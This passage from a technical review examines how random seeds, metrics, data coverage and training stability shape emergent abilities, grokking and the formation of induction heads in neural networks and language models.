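The rise itself may occur because a larger network makes more attempts. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss on two artificial tasks. They suggest, but did not directly test, that each head searches separately for the right attention pattern, so having more heads makes it more likely that one finds it. The same reasoning applies to the lucky neurons in sparse parity.

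### All-or-nothing scores and sudden emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if small language models lack it and larger ones have it, with a sudden and unforeseen change in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most such changes come from the way researchers score the answers. They suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of weights *N*. The probability of getting one token right is then

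*q* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

where *c* is positive and α is negative, so *q* rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is about *q*^*L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *q*). For an answer of 40 tokens, the two scores behave very differently.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 40 | Whole answer right |
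|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

A network whose per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but it would probably score zero on a 20-question test both times. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from the probability that the correct token is among a model's top few guesses.

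Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

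Some jumps remain under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability the models assigned to the correct option had the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve before that threshold, but Du and colleagues discount this because the score can improve without any progress on the task.

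Studies of large collections of models differ on whether skills appear suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. The rest showed several kinds of irregularity, including sudden breakthroughs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard in which none of twelve benchmarks had a sharp transition. That result is compatible with each model either having a skill or lacking it, because an average over many models of similar size changes smoothly if the share of models with the skill does.

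All of this evidence concerns how scores change with model size or over training. Zhao and colleagues ask a separate question about how runs of the same size are distributed. An all-or-nothing score can mislead here too, because it can make a single smooth spread of ability look like two clusters. In the table above, seeds with anywhere between 60% and 90% accuracy per token would all score below 2% on whole answers, while seeds above 99.9% would all score close to 100%.

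A continuous loss does not compress the differences between weaker runs in this way, so clusters that remain under it are better evidence that the runs differ in kind. For addition, Zhao and colleagues averaged the highest token loss in each answer over the test. The average loss per token would have hidden many failures. For a 40-digit answer, a network that gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% in 39 places and 1% in the other has an average loss of about 0.12, as does one that gives it 89% in every place. If both write their most probable digit each time, the first gets the sum wrong and the second gets it right. The highest loss distinguishes them, at 4.6 for the first and 0.12 for the second.

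The addition runs still formed two clusters under this measure. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible peak at the model sizes where the runs divided most clearly. Taking the highest loss exaggerates the effect of a single bad token, so this test has some of the distortion that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Zhao and colleagues' MMLU results avoid this problem because they use the ordinary loss.

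Both sides are partly right if success is bimodal across seeds. The average over seeds can improve smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, even though each run either has the skill or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues call the discontinuities real in their paper, where they are referring to single networks. They write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all" in their plain-language summary, where they are referring to the chance of success.

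### Language models with a new upper layer

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights of each model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, with 80 different reinitializations for each mixture. They included the news text so that learning to answer multiple-choice questions had to compete with other learning for the model's capacity.

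The smaller model's results depended strongly on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion model over 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model did not produce valid answers. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the runs learned the answer format. Only the runs that scored clearly above 25% also recovered some of the knowledge that the questions test.

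With 10% MMLU data, the loss on MMLU was also bimodal. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap as large as theirs would occur less than one time in a thousand. The test doesn't determine how many clusters there are or what causes them. Some clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy, especially among the runs with 5% MMLU data that had all scored near zero.

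The training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that training loss determines what a model can do. Du and colleagues had found that models of different sizes with the same training loss got about the same scores. The shapes of the two distributions are not enough to decide the question, because a single peak in training loss could produce two peaks in the other loss if that loss changed steeply enough around some threshold. Showing whether models with equal training loss end up in different clusters would require comparing the two losses run by run.

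On the 10% mixture, where some runs of the smaller model succeeded and others failed, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above 25%. Success on this measure therefore depended heavily on the seed in the smaller model but hardly at all in one three times larger. The difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger model trained for five epochs and the smaller one for only two. It is also unclear how many runs there were, since the main text reports 80 for each mixture but an appendix reports 20 for the larger model. If 20 runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%; with 80 runs, the limit is about 4%. The larger model's losses still formed several clusters, so its runs differed in some ways.

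A failed run on MMLU has simply not learned the format, but in a grammar task Zhao and colleagues found two clusters for two working strategies. They trained 80 seeds for each recipe. The networks turned statements into questions and could do so by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Both rules fitted all the training questions, but only the second gives correct English for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With three layers, accuracy on such sentences had a single peak at around 70%, so most networks followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some ended at 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but they did not all learn the same rule.

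The training data affected how often networks learned each of the two rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* trained networks from 50 seeds on data without any sentences in which a clause separates the subject from the verb, and none learned the correct rule. When the data mixed sentence types, some runs learned the correct rule and others did not. Every run whose accuracy stabilized ended at either 0% or 100%, but accuracy in other runs rose and fell throughout training. Some of the runs that score between two clusters may therefore be networks that have not stabilized, and their final score depends on when training stops.

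### Complete pretraining runs

The 80 versions of a Qwen model each had a new upper layer but inherited the same lower layers, including whatever the original seed had fixed there. This could make them more alike than independent pretraining runs. But Zhao and colleagues chose a small amount of training data, close to the point where the skill begins to appear, which could make the division between runs sharper than in ordinary pretraining.

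The same division appears in complete pretraining, so it is not just a product of this method. Baherwani and colleagues examined the ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. One test asked the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds had learned to do this by the end of training and others had not. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds succeeded, and larger models also learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, jumped abruptly when a run acquired the skill. However, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and each test used a single prompt.

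van der Wal and colleagues had found that the average benchmark accuracy of these same models varied little between seeds. The two findings are compatible if a benchmark draws on many skills. Suppose that each skill is worth 100 points to a run that has it and nothing to a run that lacks it, and that half of the runs have it. The standard deviation between runs is then 50 points for one skill, but only 5 points for the average of 100 independent skills. Their method of finding unusual runs would also miss an even split. It looked for scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, and if five runs succeed and five fail, every run lies about one standard deviation away.

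In larger models, differences between seeds were large in one study and small in another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly among eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the initial weights changed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation between seeds was about two percentage points or less on all 13 benchmarks.

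On MMLU, the ten models averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing, when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. When Madaan and colleagues asked the same questions in a format that required the answer's text instead of its letter, the average was 37.5%, so the models had some of the knowledge but could not yet use the standard format. A single model with 13 billion weights improved suddenly on the standard format at around 800 billion tokens, in accuracy and in the probability it gave the correct answer. Training of the ten smaller models ended long before that point, so their similar scores do not show whether some seeds would have made such a jump while others had not.

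## Grokking: which runs generalize, and after how long

A run that has not generalized when training stops may still do so with more training. Such delays are common in grokking, where a network can generalize thousands of epochs after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues first described the effect in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic. Many later studies use modular addition, which has so few possible questions that researchers can test a network on all of them.

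### From memorizing to generalizing

In addition modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. A network can memorize the answers to its training questions, but this doesn't help it with new ones. It can also learn a method that works for every pair. One such method places the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle and adds their angles. The number 100 is at about 319 degrees and 20 is at about 64 degrees. These add up to about 382 degrees, which is the same direction as 22 degrees, where 7 lies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition had learned to add by rotation.

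They divided its training into three phases, as Ootani summarizes. In the memorization phase, the network fits the training questions, and its loss on other questions may rise. During circuit formation, the rotation mechanism grows inside the network while the memorized answers still dominate the output. In the cleanup phase, the network loses its memorized solution and accuracy on new questions climbs. A common explanation for the switch is that the rotation mechanism needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it.

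In the lookup task described earlier, memorization could permanently prevent the network from learning the better strategy, because it removed the training error that drove the attention head's growth. In grokking, weight decay keeps changing the weights after the training error is almost gone, so a network that has memorized its data can still generalize.

Researchers observe circuit formation by splitting the network's output into the part that follows the rule and everything else, then measuring how well each part does alone. The rule-following part does not always improve early. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, applied this test to networks trained to classify whether two numbers have the same parity. In four runs with plateaus of thousands of epochs, the rule-following part began to improve only about 50 epochs before the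 ordinary test loss did. The phases found in modular addition may therefore be hard to see in other tasks.

The *delay* in grokking is the time between fitting the training examples and generalizing:

delay = *T*(test) − *T*(train).

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as fitting its training data when training accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum, and as generalizing when test accuracy does the same. It classes a run as grokking if the delay between the two is longer than the time taken to fit the training data, and as learning steadily otherwise. For example, a run that fits at epoch 200 and generalizes at epoch 1,000 groks, because its delay is 800 epochs. A run that generalizes at the same epoch but fits at epoch 800 learns steadily.

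Manning-Coe and colleagues could switch a network between grokking and steady learning by multiplying its initial weights by a constant. On modular addition, with the same data, architecture and weight decay, multipliers above about 0.4 led to grokking and smaller ones to steady learning. In both kinds of run, each hidden neuron ended up responding mainly to one frequency, as the rotation method requires, so networks that generalize late can learn much the same strategy on this task as those that generalize early.

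### Fast and slow paths through training

Hu and colleagues examined what happens inside the network when different seeds lead to different onset times. They describe their study as the first to model the effect of the seed statistically and link it to specific changes during training. They trained networks with 40 different seeds on each task and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, none of which used the network's accuracy.

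Hu and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In such a model, a process moves among a few unobserved states, each state tends to produce its own range of measurements, and the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so each run can be described as a sequence of states. They chose the number of states using a score that penalizes extra ones, calculated on held-out runs.

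On modular addition, every run started in state 1, where it memorized the training data, and reached a low loss in state 3. The runs took different paths between these states, and the paths differed most clearly in the change in weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. The table gives this change, in standard deviations, for the first move out of state 1.

| Path | First change in weight norm | Time to generalize |
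|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | −1.68 | Shortest |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | −0.59 | Longer |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | −2.08 | Longest |

Only a few runs took the fast path, which had a medium-sized drop. On sparse parity, the weight norm fell on the fast path and rose on the slow one. These are correlations, since Hu and colleagues did not manipulate the weight norm to see whether the timing changed.

They call a state a *detour state* if some runs reach the accuracy threshold without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it take longer to reach the threshold. They tested the second condition with a linear regression that predicts each run's onset time from the share of its checkpoints in each state. On modular addition, states 2 and 5 are detours. More time in state 1 also goes with a later onset, but state 1 is not a detour because every run has to pass through it.

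The regression explained 98% of the variation in onset times on modular addition and 96% on sparse parity. The fit is close partly by construction, because a run that generalizes late must spend more checkpoints in the states before generalization. Hu and colleagues also point out that the regression uses the whole run, so it does not forecast onset from early checkpoints.

### Adding and removing seed sensitivity

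Unlike the arithmetic runs, all 40 runs of a standard image network followed the same path on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. To test whether the seed matters only in arithmetic, Hu and colleagues made training more stable in the arithmetic task and less stable in the image task.

For modular addition, Hu and colleagues restored layer normalization, which Nanda and colleagues had left out of the original network. Layer normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard range. Hu and colleagues also made a second change, which their text describes as a smaller batch but a figure caption describes as a lower learning rate. With both changes, the network generalized about 30 times faster, and the runs from all 40 seeds followed the same path.

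For the image task, they removed batch normalization, which also rescales the numbers inside the network, and residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train by adding a layer's input to its output. The paths now forked soon after the start. Runs on the fast branch reached the accuracy threshold after an average of 3,530 steps (standard deviation 460), while those on the slow branch took 7,260 (standard deviation 3,010).

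The table shows how much the runs differed in the share of time they spent in each state. Each setup has its own map, so the figures are only roughly comparable across setups.

| Setup | Average difference between two runs | Do the paths fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, original | 0.496 | Yes |
| Modular addition, stabilized | 0.038 | No |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.028 | No |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | 0.806 | Yes |

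This is the most informative result in the study because it shows that seed sensitivity can depend on the rest of the training setup, not just the task. Hu and colleagues made two changes at once in each task, however, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Onset also still varied in the stabilized version of modular addition, though much less, and time spent in the states still explained about half of that variation.

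### Success rates in a 12,000-parameter network

When all 40 seeds generalize, they differ in how long they take. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Ootani studied settings where many runs did not generalize before training ended. The network was a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only which questions were in the training set and their order.

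Coverage, the share of possible questions in the training set, strongly affected whether runs generalized. The table shows how many runs generalized on four tasks, each with 10,000 possible questions.

| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) mod 9 | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
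| (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) mod 10 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) mod 10 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ootani then trained ten seeds for some of these settings. At 20% coverage, 4 of 10 runs generalized on the third task and 3 of 10 on the fourth. At 30%, all 10 runs generalized on the third task and 9 of 10 on the fourth, so the seed, which had made a large difference at 20%, made hardly any. The number of possible answers also mattered more than the form of the calculation. When Ootani changed the modulus from 10 to 8, all ten runs generalized on both tasks even at 20% coverage.

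Coverage mattered more than the number of examples. With 160 examples of the third task, which is 1.6% of the possible questions, none of ten networks generalized. Ootani then divided the same number of examples between two specialist networks, 80 of multiplication for one and 80 of addition for the other, which covered 80% of each smaller task. With a weight decay of 0.1, all ten pairs solved the combined task. The specialists also had the advantage of being given the intermediate results, but a single network trained to write out those results still failed with all ten seeds.

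The strength of weight decay had an equally large effect on networks learning (*a* + *b*) mod 10 from 80 of the 100 possible questions. The success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01 and 90% at 0.1, but no seed succeeded at 1.0. The paper reports using ten seeds per setting, although a rate of 27% must come from more. If the 90% comes from ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

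In one set of ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1, every run generalized. The jump came at about epoch 320 for the fastest seed and about epoch 760 for the slowest. But training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy in these runs, so many would probably count as steady learning under Manning-Coe and colleagues' definition. Ootani's results are better evidence about whether and when a network generalizes than about long delays after memorization.

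### Same seed, different rounding

Ootani also repeated runs with the same seed while changing only the rounding errors. For (*a* + *b*) mod 10 with a weight decay of 0.01, Ootani trained a network twice from each of 300 seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects rounding because it changes the order in which the computer sums numbers. The outcome changed for 49 seeds. Accuracy fell from 80% to 0% for seed 57 and rose from 25% to 100% for seed 132.

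The number of successful runs rose only slightly, from 74 to 81. Of the 49 seeds whose outcome changed, 28 went from failure to success and 21 from success to failure, a split that chance alone could easily produce. In a similar comparison with a weight decay of 0.1, 19 of 100 seeds had different outcomes on a CPU and a GPU, though the overall success rates were 86% and 85%.

If the seed had no influence, these success rates would produce about 115 changes in outcome in the thread experiment and 25 in the processor experiment. The thread experiment had only 49, so the seed clearly affected the outcome there. The seed had less influence in the processor experiment, where 14 runs failed on one processor and 15 on the other, but only 5 seeds failed on both. The other 19 seeds failed on one processor and succeeded on the other, so most of these failures can't be blamed on a bad seed alone.

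Some outcomes may have changed because of only one or two test answers. With 80 of 100 questions in training, at most 20 remain for testing, so each answer is worth at least five percentage points, and one or two could move a run near the 70% cut-off to the other side. When Ootani moved the cut-off between 60% and 80%, the number of changed outcomes ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread experiment and from 8 to 23 in the processor experiment. But accuracy in the thread experiment changed by an average of 17 points, which suggests that many differences were larger than one or two answers.

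Ootani's early results suggested three conclusions that turned out to be wrong: that the network couldn't learn the task (*a* × *b* + *c* × *d*) mod 10, that using a different number of threads reduced the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that using a graphics processor reduced it from 95% to 45%. The effects of threads and processor on the success rate disappeared when Ootani compared the conditions across many seeds, using the same seeds in each.

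Ootani attributes all three mistakes to the seed, but the supposed limit on ability seems to have a different cause. The network failed to learn that task with any of the ten seeds when the training set covered about 8%, but learned it almost perfectly when the training set covered 40%. Repeating a run with new seeds can reveal that a result was unlucky, but finding out whether the training setup falls just short of what the task needs requires changing the setup.

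### Model size and the start of the delay

Whether a network groks depends partly on its size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on half of all possible questions in a modular division task. The smallest networks learned neither the training questions nor the test questions. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Only still larger networks memorized first and generalized later.

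The explanation is again a race between memorizing and generalizing. To time memorization alone, the study trained each network on an equally large set of questions with random answers, which could only be memorized. Small networks took longer to memorize this data than to learn division. Both times fell as the networks grew, but memorization time fell faster. A consistent delay before generalization appeared at about the size where memorization became faster. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly predicted the order of the sizes at which the delay appeared, but it was typically about 48% too high. The study also fitted formulas for the two times, another attempt to forecast onset.

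The study ran ten seeds for each of 1,736 combinations of model size and modulus. It counted a combination as consistently grokking only if all ten runs generalized after a delay, however short. In total, 1,102 combinations met this standard, 633 had at least one seed that generalized immediately, and one remained undecided. Five seeds would have been enough for most combinations, since a five-seed study would have classified only 76 of them differently, or about 4%.

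Near the edge of the grokking region, results from only five seeds could be misleading. With a modulus of 199 and a width of 364, the first five seeds all had a delay, but three of the next five had none. The overall pattern across model sizes is stable from seed to seed, but the exact edge of the region depends on how many seeds the researcher tries.

When runs were repeated with the same seeds on another type of graphics processor, the presence or absence of a delay matched in 234 of 235 cases, and later in 192 of 200. This is much closer agreement than Ootani found, but the two studies measured different outcomes. In the first, the outcome changed only if the delay appeared or disappeared, not if its length changed slightly, whereas Ootani recorded whether the network generalized at all.

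### Brief changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang investigated when during training a run's outcome becomes settled, which success rates do not show, by briefly changing the weight decay at different points on the plateau. They saved the complete state of a run, continued it with slightly stronger or weaker weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored the original setting. Each branch started from the same state, so any later difference in the onset of generalization came from the temporary change. They did this about 239,000 times over 70 runs and three tasks.

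In one run of the even-or-odd task, the network generalized at about epoch 9,600. Briefly raising or lowering the weight decay, by at most 5% of its normal value, changed when this happened. Up to about epoch 5,000, these pulses shifted the onset unpredictably, and stronger pulses did not have consistently larger or smaller effects. From about epoch 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, extra weight decay made the network generalize sooner, less made it generalize later, and stronger pulses had larger effects.

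Lin and Wang also checked whether a pulse led to a different solution. They mixed the weights of the original and altered networks, taken when each first reached 95% accuracy, in varying proportions and tested the resulting networks. If these do much worse than both of the networks they were mixed from, a barrier of high loss separates the two solutions. Early pulses often produced such barriers, but late ones rarely did. A late pulse therefore mainly changed when the network generalized, while an early one could also change which solution it reached. In modular addition, however, the barriers were low well before the effects on timing became regular.

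The same change from irregular to regular effects appeared with many different initial weights, but Lin and Wang selected most of these runs for having a long plateau and a sharp rise. In the even-or-odd task, they trained networks from 1,000 sets of initial weights, and 177 reached 95% test accuracy within 10,000 epochs. Of these, 105 met all their criteria, and they studied the first 30. For sparse parity, they used 24 of 508 runs. They used every run they trained only for modular addition, where all 16 seeds grokked in much the same way. The pattern is therefore well established for runs that grok in the classic way, but not for all runs of a training recipe.

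Of the 1,000 runs, 177 generalized. Every run used the same training examples, and each update used all of them, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. Ootani had fixed the initial weights and varied the choice and order of the data. Some runs generalized and others did not in both experiments, so either source of randomness can by itself determine whether a run generalizes.

Changes in weight norm also differed between these experiments. On the even-or-odd task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its starting level on the plateau while the pulse effects became regular. In modular addition, it fell before the network generalized. The mid-sized drop that Hu and colleagues found may therefore be a useful sign of early onset in some tasks without being a general cause of it.

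The irregular effects of early pulses may help explain Ootani's results. A different number of threads changes the rounding from the first step, when even a small disturbance could send a run towards a different solution. Nobody has tested this by introducing the rounding difference later in training.

### Closeness to the boundary and stability of training

In these experiments, the seed matters most when the training setup is barely sufficient for the network to generalize. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which this effect can be calculated. Each example has one weak feature that perfectly predicts its label and *d* random features unrelated to the label. The model first uses the random features to fit most of its *n* training examples, then slowly learns to rely on the predictive feature.

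With fewer random features than examples, they cannot explain all the labels, and the error that remains drives the learning of the clue. When *d* reaches *n*, the random features can explain everything and this error disappears. The boundary between generalizing and not generalizing therefore lies at *d* = *n*. Below it, without weight decay, the time to reach 95% test accuracy is approximately

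*T* = *n*/(2ε(*n* − *d*)) × ln(1.645 × √(*d*/(*n* − *d*)) × (1 − θ₀)/θ₀).

Here ε is the strength of the clue, and θ₀ is how much the model relies on it at the start, which depends on the initial weights. The table shows the formula's results for 400 examples with ε = 0.01.

| Random features | Time from θ₀ = 0.01 | Time from θ₀ = 0.001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 509 | 740 | 231 |
| 360 | 3,096 | 4,252 | 1,156 |

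The same difference in starting weights adds five times as much training time when the recipe is closer to the boundary. This longer delay can determine whether a run succeeds before training ends. If training stopped at 4,000, both starting points would succeed with 200 random features, but only the better one would succeed with 360.

Gning and Dohmatob's model is much simpler than a transformer, because the useful clue is there from the start and the network doesn't have to discover it. In their model, weight decay is unnecessary and can only delay or prevent generalization, whereas a moderate amount raised Ootani's success rate from 20% to 90%. The model supports the claim about the boundary, but it doesn't show how much weight decay a real network needs.

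Hu and colleagues' controls show that training stability is the other main influence. But normalization does not always remove seed sensitivity. Ootani's network had normalization layers, and its outcomes still depended on the seed when coverage or weight decay was near the critical level. Hu and colleagues' stabilized network also learned about 30 times faster, which left every run more time before training ended. Stabilizing training may therefore reduce the seed's influence partly by moving the training setup away from the boundary between success and failure. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to stabilize a network and then adjust the amount of data so that its average onset stayed the same.

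## Induction heads and copying skills in language models

Unlike the arithmetic networks in the last section, which each learned a single task, a language model learns many skills from the same text, and it is hard to tell from its overall loss when it learned each one. Copying from earlier text is the easiest skill to track, because researchers know the mechanism behind it and can look for it at any point in training.

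### How an induction head copies

Suppose the text so far is "red lamp blue chair red". A model that copies from context will predict "lamp", because "lamp" came after "red" the last time. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a *previous-token head*. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity to the current position. The internal vector at "lamp" then encodes both the current token, "lamp", and the previous one, "red".

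The induction head is in a later layer. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* computed at each position in the context. At the final "red", the induction head's query matches any key that encodes that the previous token was "red". Only "lamp" has such a key, so the head attends to "lamp" and raises its probability as the next token.

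The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together, so researchers test for it by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Knowledge of language doesn't help on this test, so a head with a high score is almost certainly finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token after it.

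### The abrupt change and the altered architecture

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using a long context, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference was below 0.15 before the change, which means that the extra context made the correct token at most about 16% more probable on average. Afterwards it was about 0.4, which means that the extra context made the correct token roughly 50% more probable. It stayed near that level for the rest of training in both small and large models.

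The change is large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve. It also makes some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Two things that happen together need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to build. They let each head blend the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

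new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1).

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. When *s* is near 0, the key at "lamp" is essentially the key of "red", so one head can do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models learned to use long contexts, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that this is stronger evidence than switching off a head in a finished model, which shows only that the model needs that head. Changing when the circuit forms, and finding that the skill appears at a correspondingly different time, shows that the circuit's formation produces the skill.

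The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run for these models and could not rule out that some other change, such as a general ability to combine layers, produced both effects. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from worked examples in the prompt to a different set of heads. That dispute is about how much of in-context learning induction heads explain, not when they form.

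### Three parts that must all form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why the change is abrupt. They trained a two-layer transformer with only attention heads on a small matching task. Each example showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and the network had to supply its label. The labels were random in every example, so the network could only succeed by using the earlier pairs.

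At first the network learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

To find the cause, Singh and colleagues used a method they call *clamping*. They fixed one part of the circuit in its finished form from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest. If the loss still has a plateau, the remaining parts depend on one another to be learned. If it falls smoothly from the start, only one part was left to learn.

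| Part fixed from the start | Part left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
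| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They conclude that three subcircuits must form: one carries each token's identity forward one position, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations included the first two and treated copying as easy.

None of the three is much use without the other two, so the circuit's strength behaves like a product. In the simplest version, three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are trained to multiply to 1, and gradient descent changes *a* at the rate (1 − *abc*) × *bc*. If all three start at 0.1, *a* initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are instead clamped at 1, *a* initially grows at a rate of 0.9, about 90 times as fast.

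The product also magnifies differences between starting points, as in the chain of small weights that Rawal and DeWeese analyzed. The three numbers take about 9 units of time to reach half the target product if they start at 0.1, and about 19 if they start at 0.05. With two of them clamped, the times are 0.59 and 0.64. A network whose seed makes all three subcircuits slightly weaker at the start could therefore finish much later, even though each subcircuit on its own would hardly be delayed.

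Barez and colleagues describe the result differently, saying that many heads develop gradually and the sharp change comes from adding up their contributions. The heads' contributions do add up in the finished network, where the strongest head alone gave 98% accuracy and so did all the others without it. But when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active second-layer head, the change was still abrupt, so the parts within one circuit are enough to explain it.

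Those single-head networks also show that a head's starting weights affect how quickly it learns. Singh and colleagues trained one network for each of the eight second-layer heads, all from the same initialization. They all learned the task, but at different times and later than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network and the strongest at the end. After that, the two orders differed. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest on its own, perhaps because the first head's success changed what was left for the others to learn.

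The subcircuits also explain how the data affect when the change happens. More kinds of character delayed it by making matching, but not copying, slower to learn. More labels also delayed it, because copying became much slower to learn while matching did not. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying slower to learn, although their evidence comes from one small architecture and one artificial task.

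Induction heads begin to form at similar times across seeds when measured by their matching scores. Aoyama and colleagues derive a formula that predicts this onset from batch size and context length. They trained two-layer language models with 50 million weights on a billion tokens, using three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. The point where the strongest head's matching score began to climb varied little between seeds. Three seeds would usually miss a rare late run, but the result fits the narrow window that Olsson and colleagues found.

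### Ten seeds of Pythia on one copying task

A model can have an induction head and still get a copying question wrong. In the Pythia study described earlier, which covered models with 14 million to 410 million weights, Baherwani and colleagues tested whether models answered correctly, not whether they had induction heads. Their main test showed the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. A run counted as successful if the model gave the correct token the highest probability at the final checkpoint, step 143,000.

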